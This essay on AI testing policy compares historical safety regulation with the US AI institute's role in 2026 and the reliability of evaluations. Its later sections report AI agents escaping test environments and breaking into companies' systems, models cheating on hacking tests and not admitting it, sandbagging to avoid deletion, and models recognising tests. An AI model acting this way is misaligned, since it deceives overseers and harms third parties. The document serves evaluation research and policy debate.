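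The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* was still weak. It required inspectors to state every six months whether a boat's boilers were "sound and fit for use", but it did not specify how to find out, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board. The committee also criticized a rule that crews must open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, warning that this could cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent unless the crew kept pumping water into the boiler.

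The committee considered hydrostatic pressure the only practicable way to test a boiler's strength. An inspector pumps the boiler full of water at well above its working pressure. A weak boiler splits but doesn't explode, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. Inspectors seldom or never did this, since the law didn't require it. French inspectors already used the test, and a panel advising Philadelphia's city councils had recommended something similar years before the *Moselle* sank.

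Congress therefore had better material in 1838 than it used. One likely reason is that few people had read it. The Franklin Institute's report appeared in the Institute's own journal and in only 500 separate copies, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The commissioner of patents reprinted long extracts in an edition of 10,000, but not until 1849. The government also had no permanent office to turn the findings into rules. The Institute had finished its study, and nobody in Washington was responsible for defending it line by line while Congress drafted the bill.

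The second law, of August 1852, followed eight months in which steamboat disasters killed more than 700 people. This time the U.S. Congress required a hydrostatic test every year, at one and a half times the permitted working pressure for high-pressure boilers. It capped the permitted pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler. Salaried federal inspectors carried out the tests and issued licenses to engineers and pilots.

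Working engineers supplied much of the useful expertise behind the 1852 act. Their associations sent delegates to Washington, including Alfred Guthrie of Chicago, who had spent decades investigating accidents at his own expense, often traveling disguised as an ordinary passenger. He became one of the first nine supervising inspectors. The engineers wanted qualified crews and the hydrostatic test, and distrusted most safety gadgets.

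The Franklin Institute's laboratory contributed most clearly to the new law through its work on fusible alloy, a metal that melts when a boiler gets too hot and so lets steam escape or sets off an alarm. By 1855 the Treasury Department had put a device based on this work, the Evans safety guard, on hundreds of boats. Although scientists had this solution ready, Bernhardt found that it apparently worked badly. Engineers called it "humbug", and by the early 1860s it was no longer in use.

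Langlois and colleagues later compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people traveled. They found no effect from the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The act may not explain the whole drop, because pumps that could feed water to a boiler while the boat was stopped had come into wide use shortly before it. Travel had also been getting safer for decades without effective regulation.

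Multiplying their death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 1,550 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers under the weak law, between 1839 and 1852. A better law could probably have prevented many of these deaths, though not all.

In 1966 the historian John Burke described this history as enlightened regulation replacing a failed free market. Langlois and colleagues disagree, and suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding and sharing research than by making rules. If so, a testing body can be worth having even if it never leads to a mandate. But they don't measure the effect of the research directly, while the drop after 1852 is clear in their data.

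### Coal mines

Of the three cases, the Bureau of Mines is the most like today's AI institute, because for its first 31 years it had no right to enter a coal mine without the operator's consent. Congress created it in 1910, after a decade in which more than 2,000 coal miners died each year. The bureau could do research and investigate accidents but could not inspect mines, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* by MSHA, the present federal mine safety agency.

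The bureau was good at research. In an experimental mine near Pittsburgh, its engineers set off explosions to show that coal dust could explode without gas, which many mine operators doubted. They also found that spreading powdered rock through the tunnels could stop such an explosion. Operators did not have to follow the bureau's advice.

The bureau's legal powers then grew slowly, usually after miners had died:

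- **1941.** After several explosions the year before, federal inspectors got the right to enter mines, but had no federal standards to apply.
- **1947.** After 111 men died in a dust explosion at Centralia, Illinois, Congress adopted the first federal standards for soft-coal mines. Inspectors could report violations to the operator and the state, but could not enforce anything, and the standards expired after a year.
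- **1952.** Seven months after an explosion killed 119 men at another Illinois mine, Congress made standards mandatory for underground mines and let inspectors order miners out of immediate danger. An operator still paid no fine for breaking a standard, and mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt.
- **1969.** A year after 78 men died at Farmington, West Virginia, Congress required four inspections a year of every underground coal mine. MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act passed* also lists mandatory fines for all violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones.

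Congress based the 1947 standards on a safety code that the bureau had written a year earlier, while the government was running the mines during a labor dispute. The stepping-stone argument predicts this, but Congress left out enforcement, which a technical code could not supply.

Lack of knowledge can't explain why the bureau took 59 years to get full powers. Part of the delay before 1941 was constitutional, since the Supreme Court still treated coal production as a local matter beyond Congress's reach in 1936, but that doesn't explain the following 28 years. Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* blames a powerful coal lobby for weakening one law after another, and adds that the bureau came to care more about production than safety. In 1973 the interior secretary moved enforcement into a separate agency to avoid a conflict with the bureau's work on developing mineral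 resources. The AI institute has a similar mix of duties, since it tests American models and also opposes foreign regulation of them.

It is harder to say whether the bureau's existence made Congress slower to act. Legislators could point to it as proof that the government was doing something, but its inspectors' reports also gave unions and reformers evidence against the operators. The dates don't show whether the bureau delayed legislation or hastened it.

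### Medicines

Government chemists had been analyzing American food and medicines for more than twenty years before Congress passed the first broad federal food and drug law in 1906. From 1902, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers named the "Poison Squad". Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, then caused a public outcry. The 1906 act banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs and put Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry in charge of enforcement.

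Here the drafters built on an existing institution, which fits the stepping-stone argument. The chemists' role in causing the law is less certain. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, describe three competing explanations for the growth of federal regulation in this period, only one of which is protecting the public.

The 1906 act did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. By the early 1930s the bureau had become the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and was asking for a stronger law. FDA's *Part II* recounts that the agency wanted quality standards for food, a ban on false claims about what drugs could cure, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, and a clear right to inspect factories. A bill to replace the old law spent five years in Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballent 1981) reports that by 1937 the two sides had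 settled most of their disagreements, but Congress had still not acted.

In the autumn of 1937, a drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself illegal, so the FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

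President Roosevelt signed the new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, less than a year after the first deaths. The act contained much of what the FDA had been requesting, and the agency's preparation made it possible to pass a long and detailed law quickly. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (Wax, 1995) describes how Congress reacted to the deaths by requiring proof of safety before a company could release a new drug. This requirement, which earlier versions of the bill had not included, was the act's most important provision and changed its main focus.

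Unlike the Franklin Institute a century earlier, the FDA also had permanent staff who could explain each clause of a bill to Congress and had an interest in seeing it pass. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, credits Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the agency, with documenting how its officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. That will worry people who fear an overgrown regulator, but a testing office may never get new powers unless it asks for them.

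In the early 1960s doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 drug safety law to keep the drug off the market while she asked for better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

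The new requirement also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared as safe since 1938. Companies had submitted more than 13,000 applications in those years, according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, and the agency had far too few experts to review them again. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside specialists reviewed more than 3,000 products. Health groups sued over the slow pace, and in 1972 a federal court told the agency to hurry. By 1984 the FDA had judged more than 1,000 of the products ineffective.

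A mandate can therefore create the capacity it needs, as supporters of binding AI rules argue. But the review took over two decades, while patients kept buying some useless drugs. The FDA could also recruit from the many doctors and pharmacologists who already knew how to run a clinical trial, whereas a government hiring experts to test frontier AI models would have far fewer to choose from.

### What the preparation was worth

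| Case | What was ready | What lawmakers used | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, 1838 and 1852 | Experiments and recommendations from 1836 | Very little in 1838, more in 1852 | 22 years from the federal grant to an effective law |
| Coal mines, 1941–69 | Research from 1910 and a safety code from 1946 | The code, at first without enforcement | 59 years from the bureau's founding to full powers |
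| Drug safety, 1938 | An agency and a bill | Much of the bill, plus a new rule on proof of safety | Five years from the bill, under one from the disaster |
| Drug effectiveness, 1962 | An agency, but too few reviewers | The existing agency | 22 years from the law to the end of most of the review |

Test results alone did not get an effective law through Congress in any of these cases. The deaths largely decided when lawmakers acted. Preparation had more effect on what they wrote, but only when the prepared work was in a form they could use. The Franklin Institute's sound explanation of why boilers burst influenced the 1838 act less than the FDA's unfinished bill influenced the 1938 act. A testing body that hopes to shape a law probably needs both good tests and draft language that says who must be tested, who does the testing, who pays for it and what the penalty is for refusing.

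Most of these testers did not need the industry's permission. The Franklin Institute built its own boilers, and Wiley's chemists could buy food in a shop. The government had much less success when it needed cooperation, as it did from steamboat owners in 1830 and mine operators before 1941. Like the history of crash-test ratings, these cases are better evidence for government research than for testing by agreement.

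### The disasters that led to nothing

A more serious problem is that all these cases ended in a law. Suppose a country has 100 disasters, and a testing body was ready for 50 of them. Ten of those 50 lead to a law, and so do ten of the other 50, so preparation made no difference. But a historian who studies only the 20 laws will find ten in which testers had been working for years beforehand, and could write a persuasive account of how their work helped bring about each one. To measure the effect of preparation, the historian would have to study all 100 disasters, including the 80 that produced no law. If Cairney and Zahariadis are right that most policy windows close unused, a great many disasters produce no law.

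The sources make this problem worse, because much of the published history of mine and drug regulation comes from the agencies that the laws created or strengthened. These agencies have good records, but they also have an interest in presenting their history as progress. A testing office that Congress ignored and then closed is less likely to have a published history.

Congress rejected or dropped the bills that followed the boiler explosions of 1824 and 1830, when nobody had reliable findings about the causes. Those findings existed by the time the *Moselle* explosion of 1838 led to a law, which fits the idea that preparation helps. But the *Moselle* explosion also killed more people than either of the earlier ones, and the president was already pressing for a bill that the Senate had passed three months before.

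## Did US testing capacity shape the response to the AI incidents of 2026?

According to the stepping-stone argument, a government with experienced testers will respond better to an AI emergency. The United States faced something close to one in 2026. AI hacking ability jumped in the spring, and in July developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' computers. The institute had been testing frontier models for almost two years by then, but it had little visible part in the government's response, and the officials in charge stopped it from publishing its reports on models.

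### April and May

In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's maker doesn't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted the model to selected partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Federal agencies and companies around the world scrambled for access, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, which traces the president's June order to this announcement. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

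The institute was in poor shape for an emergency. The White House removed the institute's new director that month after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then, ABC News reported. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, in a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

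In late April, Cairncross's office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of models like Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. The next day, the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

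Those agreements are the best evidence from 2026 that existing capacity helps in a crisis. When officials suddenly wanted to see more models before release, the institute already had working relationships with developers and earlier agreements it could copy. But the White House was already considering a different lead tester.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, after postponing it in May. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access, and the final text asks for up to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The text in the Federal Register never mentions the institute. NIST, its parent agency, has only an advisory role:

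| Task | Who leads | NIST's role |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted, along with several White House officials |
| Decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | Not on the list of officials to consult |
| Design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted |
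| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Not on the list of officials to consult |

It is reasonable to put the NSA in charge of hacking tests because it knows more than a civilian office about attacks on well-defended networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

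The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order sets up no comparable process for biological weapons or loss of control. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warns that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order could not force them to, because one clause rules out using its model-testing section to create a mandatory license or permit.

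### The halt on model reports

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, reported that the institute was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

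A critic writing in Tech Policy Press said the government was censoring civilian bodies whose work is meant for the public. Republicans had doubts too. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt, and in his *CAISI Letter* he praised the institute for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). That comparison helps a government that wants to promote American AI, so the halt hurt the administration too.

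By November, the Associated Press was reporting, in the story ABC News carried, that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". But on November 24 the institute issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Both can be true if the halt covers only findings about particular models, as the Journal described it, and not guidance on methods. The institute had taken comments until March 31 on an earlier guide of this kind, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

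Other technical work at NIST continued. In July the agency launched a platform that uses unpublished data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On November 9 it released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, including AI agents (NIST, 2026). The halt on model reports may have had exceptions, since the institute's evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that summer is publicly known.

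Guidance on methods is useful to anyone drafting a testing law. But a legislator who wants to know whether a model now on sale can help someone make a weapon needs the results, which the White House withheld.

### Release decisions in June and July

The government's most forceful actions that summer concerned who could use a model. In the second week of June, it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic." OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 in stages.

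By mid-July the government was deciding which organizations could get early access to the most capable models, under a program called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Officials were using something like a licensing power, although Congress had not passed a licensing law.

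The institute may have supplied test results for some of these decisions. If it did, the halt on its reports kept outsiders from checking whether officials followed the evidence. Developers who wanted to challenge a decision or legislators who wanted to write a better procedure would have had little evidence to use.

### The break-ins and the August framework

In July OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 3, days after these disclosures, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had finalized its voluntary hacking tests.

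Officials decided to build the framework because of what Mythos could do, before the public knew about any of the break-ins. The June order had already set a deadline of August 1, so the timing doesn't show that the framework was a response to the break-ins, although officials may have changed details in the last week.

A larger institute might not have prevented the break-ins either. An evaluation before release can measure how well a model hacks, but these models got out during tests, and the institute's agreements cover the models, not the security of a developer's test environment. Catching flaws in that security requires evaluators inside the company or rules on how developers handle unreleased models. Advocates of binding requirements asked for both in the autumn.

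Experienced testers at the institute could have been more useful after the break-ins. They could have examined the models and the records of what happened, then published findings that gave Congress an account independent of the companies. Instead, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10 to ask for the facts. After the companies replied by letter, Casar complained on September 2 that neither had been open enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

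The administration kept the framework secret. White House staff went over it with invited companies, including Nvidia, on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether any allied government could qualify for early access.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. It received 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out almost everything (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later refused to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reuters describes the institute as having a role in the framework, but outsiders can't tell whether it runs the tests, advises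 the NSA or only receives the results.

### October and the move toward the White House

On October 12 Reuters relayed news that three of the institute's senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

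Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. An adviser in the White House may influence decisions that staff at a distant laboratory would never hear about, but legislators have less reason to trust results that political appointees see first.

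The new Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Jay Clayton, the task force's chairman, and Cairncross will run a working group on the September accord. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. All three jobs went to others, though a civilian testing institute could reasonably have had a leading part in each.

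### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The Associated Press reports that the American institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one but uses a larger American figure, so both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

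The British institute kept publishing in July 2026, while American model reports were on hold. It released an "Engineering Playbook" for evaluators, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guide from an international network of testing bodies. The United States is one of the network's ten members, so American evaluators can use shared methods even while their own findings stay private. The British institute also publishes a report on trends in frontier AI.

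Britain shows what a well-funded testing office can publish, but it is weak evidence of whether more money would have changed events in Washington, because its institute had steadier political support as well as a bigger budget. The models and their developers were also mostly American, so British officials did not decide who could use Mythos.

### Too small, or bypassed?

The institute may have played a small part in the response because it never had enough capacity. An office with $10 million and no permanent director could hardly handle an emergency involving several developers at once. White House officials needed answers about Mythos quickly and turned to agencies with more staff and classified computing. If so, the events of 2026 are weak evidence of what an institute with $80 million could have done.

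The other explanation is that officials bypassed capacity they already had. A small budget can't explain why they told the institute to pause its public reports, since publishing a finished report costs very little, or why NIST is missing from the list of those the NSA's director must consult. The officials who complained of duplicated work evidently thought the institute could do at least some of that work.

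Politics explains the halt in publishing better than the institute's size does, though its size, together with the NSA's expertise, may explain who got the hacking tests. Politics and size also reinforce each other, because a small office with no statute of its own is easy to overrule, but more money would not have changed who could give the institute orders.

The government drew on existing expertise in 2026, which gives the capacity claim some support. But it relied mainly on intelligence and defense agencies, whose classified work gives Congress little to put in a public law. The institute had more influence on legislative proposals. Obernolte's, OpenAI's and Cantwell's would all build on it or on NIST, but none had become law by early December.

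Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Drafts of the order and the framework.** These could show whether the drafters passed over the institute because it lacked staff, or because they wanted control of the results.
- **The institute's workload.** If it turned models away or finished evaluations too late to matter, size was a real limit. If it finished on time and officials ignored the results, more staff would not have helped.
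- **A budget increase by itself.** Congress could raise the institute's funding without protecting its right to publish. If model reports remained on hold after that, money was not the main obstacle.
- **Biological risk.** The order's benchmark doesn't cover biology, so the NSA's skill at hacking is no reason to leave the institute out. If officials use its biological findings, the loss of the hacking work looks like a sensible division of labor. If they ignore those too, it looks more like a deliberate bypass.

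The first two depend on records that the administration has so far kept private. The last may be easier to check, because the science advisers' report is supposed to cover biosecurity. If the report cites the institute's unpublished evaluations, outsiders will have their first good evidence that test results still reach the people making decisions.

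## Are AI evaluations reliable enough to carry legal force?

Even if test results reach the right officials, they may not hold up in court. Once a law attaches a penalty to a result, a company that could be penalized can ask a judge to review the test itself. Carmakers won such a case in 1972, and the ruling shows roughly what AI testers would have to prove. By its standards, AI evaluations can already support duties to provide access, undergo testing and report incidents, but they can seldom support a pass-or-fail rule for models.

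### A crash dummy in court

The 1966 vehicle safety act required every federal standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". In the early 1970s the regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to install restraints that work without any action by occupants, which in practice meant airbags. A car complied if the forces on a dummy stayed below set limits in tests such as a 30-mile-per-hour barrier crash. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association challenged the rule.

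Carmakers lost most of their argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The Sixth Circuit held that NHTSA could demand technology they had not yet perfected, and that it could reasonably prefer airbags to belts. But the court struck down the paragraph that specified the crash-test dummy. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from an engineering society, which had written it in general terms for researchers. A dummy that met it could have a very stiff or very flexible neck, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces measured on the head. The rules for building the head and chest were loose too, so two laboratories could crash identical cars, follow the specification and get different results.

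The court set out what "objective" meant in this case:

- If testers exactly duplicate the conditions, they have to get identical results.
- A rational test procedure has to show decisively whether the product complies.
- The verdict has to rest on instrument readings and not on anyone's opinion.

NHTSA had promised not to penalize a carmaker if the agency concluded that differences between dummies had caused a bad result. The judges called this promise "illusory" because it depended on the agency's own judgment. They also refused to make carmakers develop a safety device and the means of testing it at the same time. NHTSA had to specify the dummy properly first, then give carmakers reasonable time to comply.

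Judge William Miller dissented in part, arguing that the act required the safety standard to be objective, but not the dummy used to check compliance. He feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a life-saving device. NHTSA created new dummy specifications in 1973, according to a technical paper by Rhule. But the uncertainty was not limited to the dummy, and Ford was soon back before the Sixth Circuit over what the ruling meant for a later amendment.

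Even if Congress left the word "objective" out of an AI law, courts would still ask whether officials had acted arbitrarily. A company with a blocked model would probably make the same complaints about the test that Chrysler made about the dummy. It could also argue that the test had little to do with the harm. The carmakers similarly argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury, but the judges had already rejected the dummy on other grounds and did not rule on that point.

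### Repeating an AI test

A language model's output is partly random, so two identical runs can end differently. Testers therefore run an exercise many times and report a rate. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that fetches the hidden file in ten or more of 20 runs, and a model's true success rate is exactly half. The model will stay under the limit by luck about 41 percent of the time. Two competent testers who each did 20 runs would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. More runs would help, except with models very close to the limit.

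Small changes in the instructions can affect results even more than luck does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. These results are tentative, as peralice acknowledges, because they come from a couple of days' work on one environment. Still, the wording of the prompt can affect the result of an AI test much as the dummy's neck affected the result of a crash test. A legal test would have to fix that wording, along with the model's tools, time and computing power.

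Evaluators have not agreed on how to test AI reliably. Early in 2026, NIST said consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". By February the international network of testing bodies had reached what NIST called a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation. That summer NIST drafted a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Customized tests make sense for an organization choosing software for its own purposes, but a law that binds every developer needs a test that applies to all of them in the same way.

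Publishing every detail of an AI test would make it repeatable but less useful over time. Carmakers can read the whole crash-test procedure and rehearse it, but their cars still have to absorb the impact. If AI developers can read the test questions, the answers may end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and the score will no longer measure ability. Models also learn to exploit flaws in public benchmarks. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from one of these, TerminalBench 4.0, the model took advantage of known weaknesses in the scoring.

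NIST's evaluation platform, which Kelley reported on in July, grades models on exclusive data to avoid the problem of leaked questions. Secrecy keeps the questions useful for longer, but it means a developer can't be sure its own tests will match the government's, which was one of the Sixth Circuit's main concerns. An agency could publish its procedure and some sample questions, keep the real questions secret, and let a judge or an outside expert with a security clearance inspect the secret ones in a dispute.

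### Scores that come out too high or too low

Hacking tests seem to meet the demand for instrument readings. A model either finds the hidden string of characters or doesn't, and a computer can check. But a model may find the string by a route that the testers did not intend, such as looking up the solution online or breaking into the evaluation software. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the British institute checked attempted to cheat in some of its hacking tests. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

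The British testers use an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs, and they read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. They can't rely on the models to admit taking shortcuts. When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have honestly misunderstood the rules. Someone therefore has to decide whether a shortcut was cheating or a clever solution, and the Sixth Circuit wanted to keep that kind of opinion out of the verdict.

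Testers also make mistakes. UK AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If nobody had noticed the error, the failed task would have counted as evidence that the model was bad at hacking. UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may leave evaluators too little time to check for such problems, and a legal deadline would add to that pressure. It also says that cheating has already significantly affected METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

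Scores can also come out too low because of weak elicitation. Testers may choose poor tools or give up too soon, or a model may hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By January 2026 the British institute had found that models could sandbag when someone told them to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. (IAPS is a think tank.)

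Elicitation has no natural end point. Testers can prove that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but they can't prove that nobody will ever get more out of it. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports a result that needs little interpretation. In spring 2026 the congressional auditor secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, four of the most used AI platforms. GAO got past the safeguards on all four with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, it obtained information from each platform that could help someone plan an attack, and it checked with experts that the information was viable. A failed attempt would have shown only that GAO's staff had not found a way past the safeguards.

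### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a law lets developers release a model only if it attacks outside computers in fewer than 0.1 percent of tasks. A tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no attacks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. The highest rate the tester can't rule out is the one at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equals 0.05. When *p* is small, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

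| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate the tester can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

Showing that the model meets the limit therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an attack. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by any of the four models examined, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of separate trials.

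A rule that allowed no failures would also reject many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the limit, would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Allowing one failure in about 4,750 trials would protect the public equally well and cut the chance of rejecting such a model to about 8 percent. Treating developers fairly therefore requires more testing, which a small office may not be able to do.

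The number of trials also matters when some of them fail. Suppose a model uses passwords it was not given in 3.1 percent of trials. If the tester ran 1,000 trials, the true rate is probably between 2 and 4 percent. With three failures in 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

If a competitor's model had a true rate of 3.3 percent, a tester would need roughly 120,000 trials of each model to have a good chance of telling the two apart. If the competitor's rate were 39 percent, a few dozen trials would be enough. AI tests can reliably find such big differences, but a company whose model narrowly failed to meet a legal limit would have a good case that the result was due to chance.

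All these figures assume that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 separate pieces of evidence. A clean record is then consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's statistical guidance similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Lawmakers care about the wider population because nobody will meet the exact test scenarios in real life.

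### When the model recognizes the test

The calculation also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In British tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being evaluated in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the model before it.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose a model does behave differently when it recognizes a test, and it completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognizes the test in 80 percent of them. Only the other 600 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize the test. By the statistical rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), the tester can no longer rule out a failure rate of 0.5 percent, five times the legal limit. Running more trials of the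 same kind would help little, because the sample would still be unrepresentative.

Testers can't solve this by discarding the trials in which a model mentions being tested, either. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, so most affected trials would look like the others. Closer monitoring may not expose them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), based on tests before release, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

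If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its results will look too good. In peralice's experiment, a tester who saw only the runs with the added line would have underestimated cheating about fivefold. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, whether correctly or incorrectly, changed its success rate substantially in either direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. The researchers published with OpenAI, which would like its models to behave better in use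 than in tests, but their experiment suggests that awareness alone is too simple an explanation for why models behave differently in tests.

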